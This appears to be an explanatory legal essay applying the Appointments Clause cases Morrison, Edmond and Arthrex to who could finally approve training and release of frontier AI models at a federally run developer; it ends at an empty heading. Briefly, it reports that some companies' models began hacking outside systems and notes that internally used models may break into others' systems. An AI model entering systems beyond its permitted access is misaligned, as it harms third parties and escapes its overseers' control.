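# Principal and inferior officers: who may make final decisions on training and releasing frontier AI models at a federally run developer

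## The constitutional rule and the decisions it would govern

The Appointments Clause of the US Constitution (Article II, section 2, clause 2) sets out how federal officers are appointed. The President must nominate the most senior officers and the Senate must confirm them, but Congress may allow a simpler process for the rest. Courts have applied the Clause to tax judges, patent judges and a panel of doctors. No court has applied it to a person who decides whether to train or release a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, because private companies build those models in the United States and their executives are not federal officials. If the federal government came to run one of these developers, the Clause would limit who could approve a training run or a release without a higher official being able to stop it. Lawyers would have to work out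 those limits from cases about quite different work.

### Two routes to office

Under the first half of the Clause, the President "shall nominate, and by and with the Advice and Consent of the ..." appoint ambassadors, Supreme Court judges and "all other Officers of the United States" whose offices Congress has created by statute. As an exception, Congress may by law allow "inferior Officers" to be appointed by the President without the Senate, by a court, or by one of "the Heads of Departments". A department head is the person or board that leads a freestanding executive body, such as a cabinet secretary.

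Lawyers call an officer who must be confirmed by the Senate a principal officer, although the word "principal" does not appear in the Clause. A principal officer has no superior except the President. *Edmond v. United States* (1997) defines an inferior officer as one whose work is directed and supervised at some level by Senate-confirmed officials. "Inferior" refers to rank in a chain of command, and many inferior officers hold powerful jobs.

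The exception applies only when Congress provides for it "by Law", so it requires a statute. Without one, an executive order could not give the Secretary of Energy the power to appoint the head of a new AI laboratory. Congress can also leave the exception unused, so Senate confirmation does not prove that someone is a principal officer. For example, the Senate confirms US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district, but courts of appeals have classed them as inferior officers.

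The Framers had a separate reason for each half of the rule. Alexander Hamilton defended the first half in *The Federalist* No. 77 (1788), an essay urging New Yorkers to accept the new Constitution. He argued that if an appointment turned out badly, the President would be blamed for nominating and the senators for approving, though not equally. New York then used a small council that made appointments behind closed doors, and Hamilton complained that nobody could tell whom to hold responsible. Delegates added the exception for inferior officers in the last days of the 1787 convention, with little discussion. In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Supreme Court explained the exception as a matter of convenience, because the Framers foresaw that offices would grow numerous and that sending every name to the Senate would become a burden.

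In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court of the United States observed that Senate confirmation can be lengthy and can keep the executive branch from filling posts promptly, whereas a department head could simply appoint someone. A vacancy of several months would be serious for an office that had to rule on every new AI model, because either nobody could approve anything or somebody without a valid appointment would. Approvals by an invalidly appointed official would invite a lawsuit. Earlier in the Braidwood litigation, a trial judge had stopped the government from enforcing certain health-insurance requirements against the plaintiffs because, in the judge's view, the officials responsible for them needed Senate confirmation and lacked it. The Supreme Court disagreed about those officials and reversed, but the dispute over their appointments had put the requirements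 at risk for years.

An officer holds a continuing position under federal law and exercises significant authority, a test the Supreme Court developed in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) and *Lucia v. SEC* (2018). Someone who only advises, or who does technical work on another person's instructions, is an employee, and the Appointments Clause does not govern their hiring. Anyone with the power to approve a frontier model's release on the government's behalf would very probably be an officer, either principal or inferior.

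### What a federalized AI developer would be

A federalized AI developer would be a frontier developer that the federal government owns or runs. It might be a laboratory inside a department, a corporation that Congress charters, or a company that keeps its private shareholders while federal officials take over its decisions about training and release. Control is a more useful test than ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats state control as a range, with seizure of a company at the far end. Well before that point, it notes, custody of the models, authority over release, control of access, and the final say over decisions can all pass to the government.

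Buying shares would not by itself federalize a developer. Public stakes in AI companies were under discussion in mid-2026. The administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, though Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for one in OpenAI. A month later Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a 5% holding in each leading company for US public funds, which would be too small a stake to give the government control over when a model is released.

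The closest precedent concerns the passenger railway Amtrak. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a free-speech case, the Supreme Court held that a corporation was part of the government where Congress had created it by special statute to serve public ends and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Court treated Amtrak as governmental again in 2015, in a dispute over the railway's part in writing performance standards. Applying the same test to decide whether an AI company's managers are federal officers is an inference.

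By late 2026 the federal government had moved somewhat towards controlling frontier AI developers but hardly at all towards owning them. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement that, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), could let the government see a new model up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any authority to require a licence or advance clearance for AI models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes. Ten days later the government used export-control powers to cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to switch both off for everyone.

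The federal government then went back to persuasion. In September, six companies signed a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In December, after a meeting with a federal task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, they accepted dates for hiring outside auditors and setting up safety teams. The pledges remain voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The Cairo Review's mid-year judgement that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization" still holds. In its account of the June dispute, cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised a decision together, and it was unclear which of them had the authority to make it. A federalized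 developer's founding statute would need to specify who has that authority.

### The decisions, in order

The officials in charge would face at least seven decisions over the life of one model. For the purposes of the Clause, a decision is final if it binds the executive branch and no higher executive official has the legal power to stop or reverse it. The seven decisions differ widely in whether anybody can undo their effects in practice, but that does not determine whether they are final.

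The first decision is whether to start a large training run, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Approval commits money, electricity and chips that other projects could have used. Engineers can halt the run at any time and delete what it has produced. Halting doesn't recover the resources already used, but nothing has yet reached anyone outside the developer.

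During the run, or in the testing that follows, the model may cross a capability threshold. This is a level of skill at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers, that the developer has chosen beforehand to trigger stronger controls. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as The Cairo Review describes it, has thresholds for cyber capability, for biological and chemical capability, and for AI self-improvement. Training past a threshold produces more dangerous weights, though staff can still delete them if no one has stolen a copy. A run continues unless someone stops it, so training can go past a threshold without anyone having decided to continue. If a statute named an approver for the start of training but not for the middle, the choice would fall to whoever happened to be watching the results.

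Internal use comes next, often well before the public has heard of the model. The model starts to write code, run experiments and perhaps help train its successor. An administrator can revoke its access in minutes, but removing its code from other systems and its work from other models may take far longer. A model used internally may also break into another company's systems, which no later order can reverse. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The six companies have promised the White House controls meant to keep models from entering digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

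A developer that offers a model to customers normally keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send in requests. It can extend this access gradually. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected technology companies and to organisations responsible for critical software. Hosted access can also end quickly, as it did in June 2026. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon of 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company announced the same day that it had to disable both models for all customers. An official who regretted approving a hosted release could therefore end it within hours, but that would not undo what customers had already done with the model. A customer who had used it to find a flaw in a bank's software, for example, would still know about the flaw.

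Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Anyone can download them, run them on private machines, pass them on, and remove the safeguards with a modest amount of further training. The developer can take down its download page, but the copies remain. Not even the President can recall them, so a superior who wanted to stop the release would have to do so beforehand.

Giving the model to the military or to allies could fall anywhere between those two cases, depending on what they receive. If the armed forces or an ally's agencies use it through American servers, the developer can close the account. If an ally receives the weights, the United States depends on that ally's promise to guard them and, if asked, delete them. In either case, what the recipients have already done with the model may be impossible to undo. The Cairo Review recounts reports from early June 2026 suggesting that the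 National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably to prepare for later attacks. By then, Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon over its refusal to support mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Inside a federalized developer, that dispute would be between two groups of federal officials, and the law would have to specify which group prevailed.

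The last decision is whether to withdraw the model. Withdrawal cuts off users' access and stops whatever they had built on the model from working. For a hosted model, this is easy to reverse, although customers can't recover the time they lose. Moon (2026), in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, reported that users' access would return on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive. Withdrawal can become permanent if staff destroy the only copy of the weights, since the developer would have to train the model again. If the weights are already public, withdrawal may be pointless because it removes only the developer's own service. Refusing to withdraw a harmful model also matters, because the harm continues until the responsible official acts.

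Who may lawfully have the last word on each of these seven decisions?

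## Does the official have a superior? Edmond v. United States

The Supreme Court has not always started by asking whether an officer has a superior. Nine years before *Edmond*, it distinguished principal from inferior officers by weighing several features of the job, and it has never overruled that decision.

### The independent counsel

That case was the Supreme Court's *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). Theodore Olson, then a senior Justice Department lawyer, had testified to a House subcommittee in 1983 about environmental records that the administration was withholding from Congress. A House committee report later suggested that his testimony was false. Under a 1978 ethics statute, if the Attorney General found reasonable grounds to investigate such an accusation against the department's own leaders further, three judges appointed an independent counsel, a prosecutor who had the department's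 full powers over the matter but acted independently of it. The judges appointed Alexia Morrison after their first choice resigned. She had a grand jury subpoena Olson, who replied that she had no authority to investigate him because she was a principal officer whom the Senate had never confirmed. A court of appeals agreed with him.

The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to one. It called the line between the two kinds of officer "far from clear" and declined to draw it, because it thought Morrison was plainly on the inferior side. It relied on four features of her job:

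- the Attorney General could remove her, though only for good cause or because she was no longer fit to do the work;
- her duties were limited to investigating and prosecuting certain federal crimes, and she had to follow the department's policies where possible;
- her jurisdiction covered only the matter that the judges had assigned to her;
- her office would end once she had finished that task.

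Justice Antonin Scalia dissented alone. He pointed out that the President could dismiss most principal officers at will, so a prosecutor with for-cause protection was harder to remove than they were. He also argued that a small jurisdiction does not make an officer inferior, since the ambassador to Luxembourg is a principal officer. That example is imperfect, because the Clause names ambassadors expressly. If a narrow jurisdiction were enough, Congress could divide the Attorney General's job among minor officials, and the President would lose the right to appoint a chief law enforcement officer. Scalia read "inferior" to mean "subordinate", as it does in the Constitution's reference to "inferior Courts" below the Supreme Court. Morrison was subordinate to nobody, so in his view she could not be an inferior officer.

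An official with standing power to approve frontier models would have little in common with the independent counsel in Morrison. The office would be permanent and cover every model the developer built, and deciding how much risk is acceptable is hard to distinguish from making policy. Congress could get closer to the 1988 case by having someone appointed to decide on a single model and then leave. Under the majority's reasoning, that person might have counted as an inferior officer even with considerable independence. But Scalia's objection would apply here too, since a series of single-model appointees could together control everything the developer released without the Senate having confirmed any of them.

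### The Coast Guard judges

Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court in *Edmond v. United States* (1997), and much of his earlier dissent became law. The case concerned the Coast Guard Court of Criminal Appeals, which hears appeals from courts-martial, the military's criminal trials. Two of its judges, Joseph Baum and Alfred Bridgman, were civilians. The Coast Guard then belonged to the Department of Transportation, and the department's General Counsel had assigned them to the court. A general counsel is not a department head, so he could not appoint even an inferior officer. Baum anticipated the problem and asked for a valid appointment. In January 1993 the Secretary of Transportation issued a memorandum "adopting" the assignments as his own appointments.

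In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a defendant whose conviction the judges had affirmed before the memorandum was entitled to a new hearing before a properly appointed panel. *Edmond* concerned six convictions that the judges had affirmed after the memorandum. Baum had taken part in all six appeals and Bridgman in two. The convictions would stand if the judges were inferior officers, because the Secretary could then appoint them, but the memorandum would have no effect if they were principal officers.

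All nine justices upheld the convictions. They agreed that a statute allowing the Secretary to appoint the department's officers covered the judges, although it did not mention them. Eight justices held that the judges were inferior officers because their work was supervised by two authorities, between which Congress had divided that role.

The Judge Advocate General, who for the Coast Guard was the department's General Counsel, oversaw the court's administration. He set its rules of procedure and met his counterparts from the other services to work out policy on reviewing courts-martial. He could remove a judge from the court without cause. But he could not reverse a ruling, and the law forbade him to use the threat of removal, or any other means, to influence the outcome of a case.

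The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces had the power to reverse. This court is part of the executive branch, and its judges are civilians confirmed by the Senate. It had to review every death sentence and any other case that the Judge Advocate General sent to it. In all other cases, it chose which defendants' petitions to hear. Its review was also narrower than the Coast Guard court's, because it did not reweigh the facts if there was some competent evidence for each element of the offence.

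The Supreme Court did not think this limit made the Coast Guard judges principal officers, because they could not make a final decision for the United States without the permission of other executive officers. Many of their rulings must have stood without close review from above, but they stood because a higher body had the power to take up the case and did not use it.

Congress could copy this arrangement for a federalized AI developer. For example, the Secretary of Energy might have the power to dismiss the official who approves releases, and the Secretary of Commerce the power to reverse the approvals. *Edmond* does not require one person to hold both powers. But the reviewer would have to be inside the executive branch. The Court explained in a footnote why the military appeals court belongs there, and it referred to permission from "other executive officers". A right to challenge releases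 before an ordinary federal judge would therefore probably not give the approver a superior.

### Who counts as a superior

Under *Edmond*, Senate-confirmed officials need only supervise an inferior officer's work "at some level", so the chain of command can be long. The head of a testing team might report to a laboratory director, who reports to an under secretary, who reports to the Secretary of Energy. The laboratory director would not need Senate confirmation as long as someone higher up had been confirmed and actually supervised the work.

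The President does not count as the superior. Scalia's opinion describes a relationship with a higher-ranking officer "below the President". The Gray Center's *Appointments and Executive Branch Staffing* (2026), a handout for lawyers, says that an inferior officer must have an executive supervisor other than the President. Cabinet secretaries also work under the President, so if his supervision were enough to make an officer inferior, Congress could let him appoint the whole cabinet without the Senate's consent.

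According to the Supreme Court, an officer is not inferior merely because other officers formally hold a higher rank or have greater responsibilities. The Framers could have written "lesser officer" if they had meant that. The Secretary of Defense, for example, outranks almost everyone in the executive branch, but the chief of an AI laboratory would not be the Secretary's inferior in the constitutional sense if the Secretary had no authority over the laboratory. The Court found support in the 1789 statute that set up the Department of Foreign Affairs, in which the first Congress called the department's Secretary a "principal officer" and the chief clerk under him an "inferior officer".

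The defendants in *Edmond* relied mainly on the importance of the judges' work. The Coast Guard court reviewed the most serious sentences, including death, dishonourable discharge and confinement for a year or more, and decided constitutional challenges. Unlike most appeal judges, its members could also weigh the evidence for themselves and decide which witnesses to believe. The Supreme Court did not dispute this, but replied that other officers it had already classed as inferior also exercised significant authority. Since every officer has significant authority, it cannot distinguish principal officers from inferior ones.

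### Are some releases too important for an inferior officer?

Justice David Souter agreed that the convictions should stand but thought his colleagues' analysis was incomplete. In his view, an inferior officer must have a superior, but an officer who has one may still be a principal officer. For example, the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, assists the Attorney General by statute but, Souter wrote, may well be a principal officer. He cited Scalia's own dissent in *Morrison*, which had said that even an officer under a department head can be a principal officer. Souter wanted to examine an officer's powers and duties in detail before classifying the officer.

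His opinion supports a challenge. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model could do irreversible harm to millions of people, so a challenger would argue that the decision belongs to someone the Senate has questioned and voted on, whatever the organisation chart looks like. The challenger could also quote Scalia's majority opinion, which described the Clause as designed to preserve "political accountability relative to important government assignments".

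*Morrison* (1988) would also help the challenger. Jeffrey Wall, a former Justice Department advocate, concludes in the Heritage Foundation's *The Inferior Officers Appointments Clause* that later cases have not overruled the *Morrison* factors and that no single test is exclusive. He lists the status of the special counsels Robert Mueller and Jack Smith as an open question. Croner (2009), in *Morrison, Edmond, and the Power of Appointments*, also regarded both tests as technically good law, although he preferred *Edmond*'s. If a court returned to the *Morrison* factors, a permanent office with authority over every frontier model would look much more like a principal office than the independent counsel's office in *Morrison* did.

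In *Edmond*, a case about judges who reviewed death sentences, eight justices rejected the argument that the importance of an officer's work makes the officer a principal one. The Court looked instead at who supervised the judges. A challenger could correctly say that a model release affects everybody while a death sentence falls on one person, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on the judges' work being minor. Supervision also partly answers the worry about accountability. If a Senate-confirmed secretary can stop a release and lets it go ahead, the public and the senators who voted for the secretary know whom to blame.

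The Coast Guard court's decisions on executions were not final, however, because the higher court had to review every death sentence. *Edmond* therefore supports letting an inferior officer approve a very serious act that a superior can still stop, but it gives little support for letting an inferior officer publish model weights before any superior has had the chance to object.

A test based on importance would also be hard to apply. Starting the training run that produces a dangerous model may matter as much as publishing weights, which looks like the most serious of the seven decisions, but nobody will know that when the run starts. Judges would have to guess at the consequences of a technology to decide how the government must appoint an official. The same test would presumably apply outside AI. Croner found 174 posts at the Environmental Protection Agency alone in the 2004 edition of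 the Plum Book, a government list of leadership and support posts that may be open to noncompetitive appointment. He accepts that many posts on the list would not be principal offices under any test. Still, a good number of officials do work that somebody could call too important for an inferior officer, and they would not know which kind of officer they were until a court ruled.

Souter's method might not help the challenger much. He had used it three years earlier in a separate opinion in *Weiss v. United States* (1994), which also concerned military judges. He asked how long the judges served, who could reassign them and how thoroughly others reviewed their work, and he compared them with judges of the Tax Court and the ordinary federal courts. He saw "a good deal of force" in the argument that some of them were principal officers, but he could not say with any certainty whether they were,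 so he deferred to Congress. He wrote that a rational choice by Congress deserves tolerance where the right label is "fairly debatable", quoting Ruth Bader Ginsburg from her time as an appeals judge.

On that approach, a court would give the benefit of the doubt to a statute that put the release official under a secretary with real authority. An executive order would have a weaker claim to that deference, because Congress would not have made a choice for the court to respect. The argument from importance would probably fail if the official were well supervised. It would be more likely to succeed if supervision were thin, since a judge who already doubted that the superior had real control might welcome a second reason to find that the official was a principal officer.

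### A laboratory chief who answers only to the President

Suppose Congress created a national AI laboratory whose chief was appointed by the President without Senate confirmation and reported directly to the President. The chief would approve training runs and releases, and the President could overrule or dismiss the chief at any time. This design might appeal to people who want quick decisions and few leaks. No court has ruled on such a post, but under *Edmond* the chief would almost certainly be a principal officer, because nobody below the President would supervise the chief's work. The appointment would then be invalid without Senate confirmation.

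Under *Edmond*, an inferior officer needs a Senate-confirmed supervisor even when the President alone made the appointment. The Clause allows Congress to let "the President alone" appoint inferior officers, but those words cover only who chooses the officer, not who supervises the officer afterwards.

The President's power to dismiss the chief would not make the chief an inferior officer, since the President can dismiss cabinet secretaries too. The agreement of Congress and the President to the arrangement would not solve the problem either. In *Weiss*, Souter read the Clause as forbidding either branch to give away its part in choosing principal officers, just as it forbids them to take over each other's part. Reducing the chief's powers would also fail as long as the chief kept enough authority to be an officer. A chief who could start training runs but not release models would do less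 important work but would still have no superior.

A drafter might try to avoid this requirement. The statute could place the laboratory inside the Department of Energy, on the department's premises and payroll, but leave the chief's decisions entirely to the chief. The Secretary of Energy would then outrank the chief without supervising the work, which the Court said was not enough. The statute could instead put a board over the chief, but if the President picked its members without the Senate, the chain of command would still contain no Senate-confirmed official.

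It would be safer for Congress to leave the Secretary in charge by statute and let the Secretary grant the chief some independence by regulation. The Watergate special prosecutor had a similar position, and the Supreme Court called him a subordinate officer. Scalia explained in his *Morrison* dissent that the President or the Attorney General could always have removed the prosecutor, if necessary by revoking the regulation that defined his authority. A Secretary who could likewise withdraw the chief's independence at any time would arguably still be the chief's superior.

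An acting chief may be a special case. In *United States v. Eaton* (1898), which the majority in *Morrison* cited, the Supreme Court allowed a vice-consul to do an absent consul's work without Senate confirmation. It reasoned that a subordinate does not become the permanent official by standing in "for a limited time" and under special conditions. On that basis, an acting chief could perhaps approve releases for a few months. An acting chief who stayed for years while the President nominated no one would be much harder to defend.

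If the chief's appointment were invalid, other appointments in the laboratory might be invalid too. For example, a head of safety testing with the power to block a release might report to the chief, who is not Senate-confirmed and whose only superior is the President. Unless a Senate-confirmed official supervised the testing, the head of safety testing would apparently need Senate confirmation too.

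The Coast Guard cases suggest what might happen to decisions the chief had already made. The defendant in *Ryder* got a new hearing. A validly appointed official could likewise reconsider a hosted release and end it if necessary, but could not recall weights the laboratory had published. The Secretary of Transportation could fix the judges' appointments with a memorandum because the judges were inferior officers. The laboratory chief would need Senate confirmation, or Congress would have to place the chief under a Senate-confirmed superior.

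If Congress added a superior, it would need to decide how much power to give that person. The Coast Guard judges had one supervisor who could remove them and another who could reverse their decisions, so the Court did not have to decide whether either power alone would have been enough.

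## Can the superior overturn the decision? United States v. Arthrex

The patent judges in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021) had two Senate-confirmed superiors. One controlled almost everything about their work, but no one above the judges in the executive branch could reverse their decisions. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Constitution did not allow a department head's appointees to make the final decision in such cases.

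### Patent judges with the last word

The Patent and Trademark Office is part of the Department of Commerce and has a Senate-confirmed Director. In 2011 Congress created the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which can reconsider patents already granted. The Director sits on the board with three other senior officials and more than 200 administrative patent judges. The Secretary of Commerce appoints every member except the Director. The judges had ordinary federal civil-service protection, so the Secretary could dismiss one only for a reason connected with the efficiency of the service.

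The case arose from inter partes review, in which anyone except a patent's owner can ask the office to reconsider the patent. The Director may open a review if the challenger is reasonably likely to win on at least one of the patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what the invention covers. In practice, the Director had delegated that choice to the board. The Director then assigns at least three board members, typically patent judges, who run something like a civil trial and must rule within 12 to 18 months.

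The losing side could ask for a rehearing, but under the statute only the board could grant one. The losing side could then appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, an ordinary federal court that hears patent cases. Once any appeal was over, the Director had to publish a certificate cancelling the claims the judges had found invalid, even if the Director thought the judges were wrong.

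Arthrex, which makes orthopaedic devices, obtained a patent in 2015 on a device for reattaching soft tissue to bone without tying a knot. It soon accused Smith & Nephew and ArthroCare of infringing the patent. Three patent judges reviewed the patent and found it invalid because an earlier patent application had already disclosed the invention. On appeal, Arthrex argued for the first time that the judges were principal officers whom the Senate had never confirmed.

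The Federal Circuit agreed. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, the court considered whether the judges' superiors could reverse a decision, how much they supervised the work, and whether they could dismiss the judges freely. Only the level of supervision suggested that the judges were inferior officers. The court struck out the judges' job protection, which it thought would make them inferior officers from then on, and ordered a new hearing before a different panel. Arthrex, its opponents and the government all asked the court to reconsider, and when it refused, they all went to the Supreme Court.

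### Control over everything except the decision

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, started from *Edmond*, where the Coast Guard judges had one superior who oversaw administration and another who could reverse their decisions. The patent judges had a superior who oversaw administration, but no superior who could reverse their decisions.

The Director had extensive administrative powers. He set the judges' pay, decided whether a review would begin and chose who would hear it. He also issued regulations and guidance on patent law, and decided which past rulings would bind later panels. Roberts wrote that the Director "is the boss, except when it comes to the one thing" that made the judges officers, their power to rule on whether an invention deserves a patent.

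The dissenters pointed out that only the Director could take the last formal step of cancelling a patent claim. Roberts replied that the Director had to publish whatever the judges decided, so the chain of command ran from the judges to the Director.

Congress could create the same problem at a federalized AI developer. Suppose a panel of three government scientists ruled on each proposed release, and the Secretary of Energy had to publish the model's weights once the panel approved. The Secretary might appoint the scientists, set their pay, write the safety standard and sign the release, but could not overturn the panel's decision. If *Arthrex* covers such decisions, this arrangement would be unconstitutional unless the Senate had confirmed the scientists.

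The government argued that the Director could get the result he wanted anyway. He could assign a case to judges who shared his views. If he learned that a panel was about to rule against his wishes, he could end the review before it ruled, and the proceeding would have no legal effect. If the panel had already ruled, he could add members to it or convene a special panel to decide whether to rehear the case. The special panel normally consisted of himself, the Commissioner for Patents and the chief patent judge, but he could change its membership at any time. The Department of Justice's *Reply and Response Brief for the United States* suggested that he could also require judges to circulate draft opinions, which would give him time to issue new guidance or end the review.

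"That is not the solution. It is the problem," Roberts answered. Congress had barred the Director from reviewing the judges' rulings, and the government was describing ways for the Director to get around that bar without taking responsibility for the outcome. A patent owner who lost this way would have had neither an impartial decision by experts nor an open decision by an accountable official, and the public would not know whom to blame.

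An AI release panel would invite the same tactics. A secretary who wanted to release a model quickly could replace two cautious scientists with two agreeable ones and then announce that the experts had approved it. If the model caused serious harm, the secretary could blame the panel, and its members could reply that the secretary had picked them for their views. A signed order overruling the original panel would be just as quick, and everyone would know who had made the decision.

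The majority did not think the threat of losing the job made up for the Director's inability to overturn a judge's decision. Even if the Director could keep a judge off future cases, the judge's earlier ruling would stand. The Secretary could dismiss a judge altogether, but only for cause. The Department of Justice argued that ignoring the Director's binding guidance would be cause enough. Even if so, a judge can follow all the guidance and still reach a result the Director thinks is wrong.

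An appeal to the Federal Circuit was not a substitute either. The Director could take part in the appeal and even disown the board's ruling, but only as a litigant asking judges for a result. Roberts reasoned that the patent judges exercised executive power, even though their work resembled a court's. The President is responsible for how officials use that power, so the supervision has to come from inside the executive branch. *Edmond* had only implied this, so *Arthrex* makes it clearer that a right to challenge a model's release in court would not give the official who approved it a superior.

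### What earlier Congresses had done

Roberts also argued that the patent board broke with long practice. In 1792, Treasury Secretary Alexander Hamilton told customs officials that the power to superintend "must imply a right to judge and direct". An early statute let people appeal Treasury auditors' decisions to the Senate-confirmed Comptroller. Today, the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions, lets agency heads review their subordinates' rulings. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that such review "certainly is the norm".

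In two public land cases, from 1856 and 1862, the Supreme Court held that the Commissioner of the General Land Office could review his subordinates' decisions even though Congress had not said so. The power came with his duty to supervise them. The Department of Justice cited a 2020 Federal Circuit decision that took the same approach. The statute in that case provided for the Secretary of the Navy to correct service records "acting through boards of civilians", and the court read it to let the Secretary overrule the boards. So if Congress put a secretary in charge of an AI laboratory and said nothing about review, a court might well find that the secretary could review subordinates' decisions. The patent statute was different because it expressly reserved rehearings to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board.

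Three members of George Washington's cabinet, Thomas Jefferson, Henry Knox and Edmund Randolph, were the first decision-makers in the patent system. Jefferson admitted that for lack of time he had given "undue & uninformed opinions" on valuable rights, and Congress abandoned the arrangement in 1793. From 1836, a Senate-confirmed Commissioner of Patents controlled the granting of patents. The Commissioner later also heard appeals from the examiners-in-chief, whose work the patent judges now do.

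The government also had historical examples on its side, some nearly as old. Under a 1793 statute, if two people claimed the same invention, three arbitrators decided who should get the patent, and their decision was final. In 1836 Congress let three examiners appointed by the Secretary of State reverse the Commissioner when a disappointed applicant appealed. Roberts answered that the members of these panels may not have been officers, and that the panels were temporary and assembled to resolve a single issue, whereas the patent judges held permanent posts.

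A board of appeals set up in 1927 looked more like the modern one, since the Commissioner was one of its members and could not overrule it. But the Senate confirmed its members, and until 1958 the court that reviewed its decisions counted as part of the executive branch. After 1958, according to Roberts, the Commissioner still seemed to have ultimate authority over whether to grant a patent.

The government's most awkward example for the majority was the ordinary patent examiner. The Department of Justice argued that since 1870 an examiner who thought an applicant deserved a patent had been able to commit the government to granting it without further review, and hardly anyone believes that examiners need Senate confirmation. The majority did not answer this point directly, and said only that it was not ruling on the board's other work, including the examination process, where the Director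 claimed authority to issue patents himself.

The two sides also disagreed about modern tribunals. Roberts found that several of the government's examples were subject to executive review. The Tax Court can review the decisions of its special trial judges, and another executive-branch tribunal can review those of the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Members of the Labor Department's Benefits Review Board appeared to serve at the pleasure of the department head who appointed them, and Roberts thought this might distinguish them from the patent judges.

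Roberts admitted that the closest matches to the patent board were perhaps the two boards that settle disputes between the government and its contractors, the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals and its Postal Service counterpart. The Administrator of General Services appoints the members of the first and the Postmaster General appoints those of the second. Appeals from both go to the Federal Circuit. Roberts did not say whether the boards were lawful. He considered them too new to show any tradition, since Congress had created both in 2006.

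The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Preserves Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that both boards could now face lawsuits. The civilian board looks more vulnerable, because its members have for-cause protection and, according to the Department of Justice, the postal board's members do not. The briefing also mentioned the Social Security Administration's Appeals Council, which makes the agency's final decision on some benefit claims. A board with the final say on AI models would be newer than any of these and could not rely on tradition either.

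### Adding review instead of removing job protection

Having found a violation, the Court had to choose a remedy. Arthrex wanted the whole system of inter partes review struck down. If the government lost on the main question, it wanted the Court to keep the Federal Circuit's remedy, which let the Secretary dismiss patent judges at will and which the government called the narrowest fix. The Supreme Court had adopted a similar remedy in 2010 for a board that regulates accounting firms, and a court of appeals had done so in 2012 for the judges who set copyright royalties.

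Roberts chose a third course, which the government had suggested as a fallback. The courts would no longer enforce the rule that only the board may grant rehearings, to the extent that it kept the Director from reviewing the board's decisions. The Director could review any final ruling in an inter partes review and replace it with his own. The rest of the statute stayed in force, including the judges' job protection.

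The Director does not have to use this power often. "What matters is that the Director have the discretion to review decisions," Roberts wrote. The board issued thousands of decisions a year, so a duty to review each one would have brought back Jefferson's problem. When the Director leaves a ruling alone, he is responsible for leaving it alone.

Roberts did not decide whether making the judges removable at will would also have satisfied the Constitution. He preferred review by the Director because it suited the office and the work. Congress had already given the Director all the powers of the Patent and Trademark Office and told him to supervise the judges, and a single official had led the office since 1836. Review by the agency's head was nearly universal elsewhere in the executive branch, and six months before the ruling, Congress had given the Director the same power over the office's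 trademark board. The majority also explained that punishing a judge afterwards leaves the judge's decision in place. Dismissal has the same limitation, whether or not the Secretary needs a reason.

Roberts sent the case to the office's Acting Director to decide whether to rehear it, instead of giving Arthrex a new panel. He reasoned that the Secretary had validly appointed the judges and that they could lawfully hear the case, but could not finally resolve it for the executive branch. Quillin and Gills (2021), in *Justices scale back “unreviewable authority” of administrative patent judges*, noted that earlier panels' rulings stood and that litigants had gained only a chance to ask for review. This modest remedy worked because a patent can be restored on paper, but it would achieve very little for model weights that were already public.

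Seven justices supported the remedy, including three of the four who had dissented on the violation. Those three thought the statute was lawful as written, but accepted that this was the right remedy if it was unlawful.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that the statute was unconstitutional but objected to the Court's remedy. He thought the violation came from two provisions working together: one let the judges cancel patents, and the other protected their rulings from review. To fix this, a court could let the Director review the rulings, as Roberts had; require Senate confirmation for the judges and let the President review their decisions; or return the power to cancel patents to the ordinary courts, which had held it for most of the country's history. Congress had not said which it would want, so he considered the choice a policy decision for Congress.

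Gorsuch thought Roberts had chosen the option that Congress had most clearly rejected. Evidence suggested that Congress wanted the patent judges to be independent of political superiors, yet the Court gave one of those superiors a power that the statute withheld. He compared trying to determine what a past Congress would have wanted to a séance. He would have set aside the decision against Arthrex and left the rest to Congress, although that would have allowed other patent owners to challenge their losses until Congress acted.

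Gorsuch noted that Congress sometimes specifies in a statute what should happen if a court finds part of it invalid. If Congress gave an independent panel of scientists final authority over AI releases without including such a provision, a court might give that authority to a cabinet secretary instead. If Congress would rather have the panel lose its power altogether, it should say so in the statute.

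### The case for the patent judges

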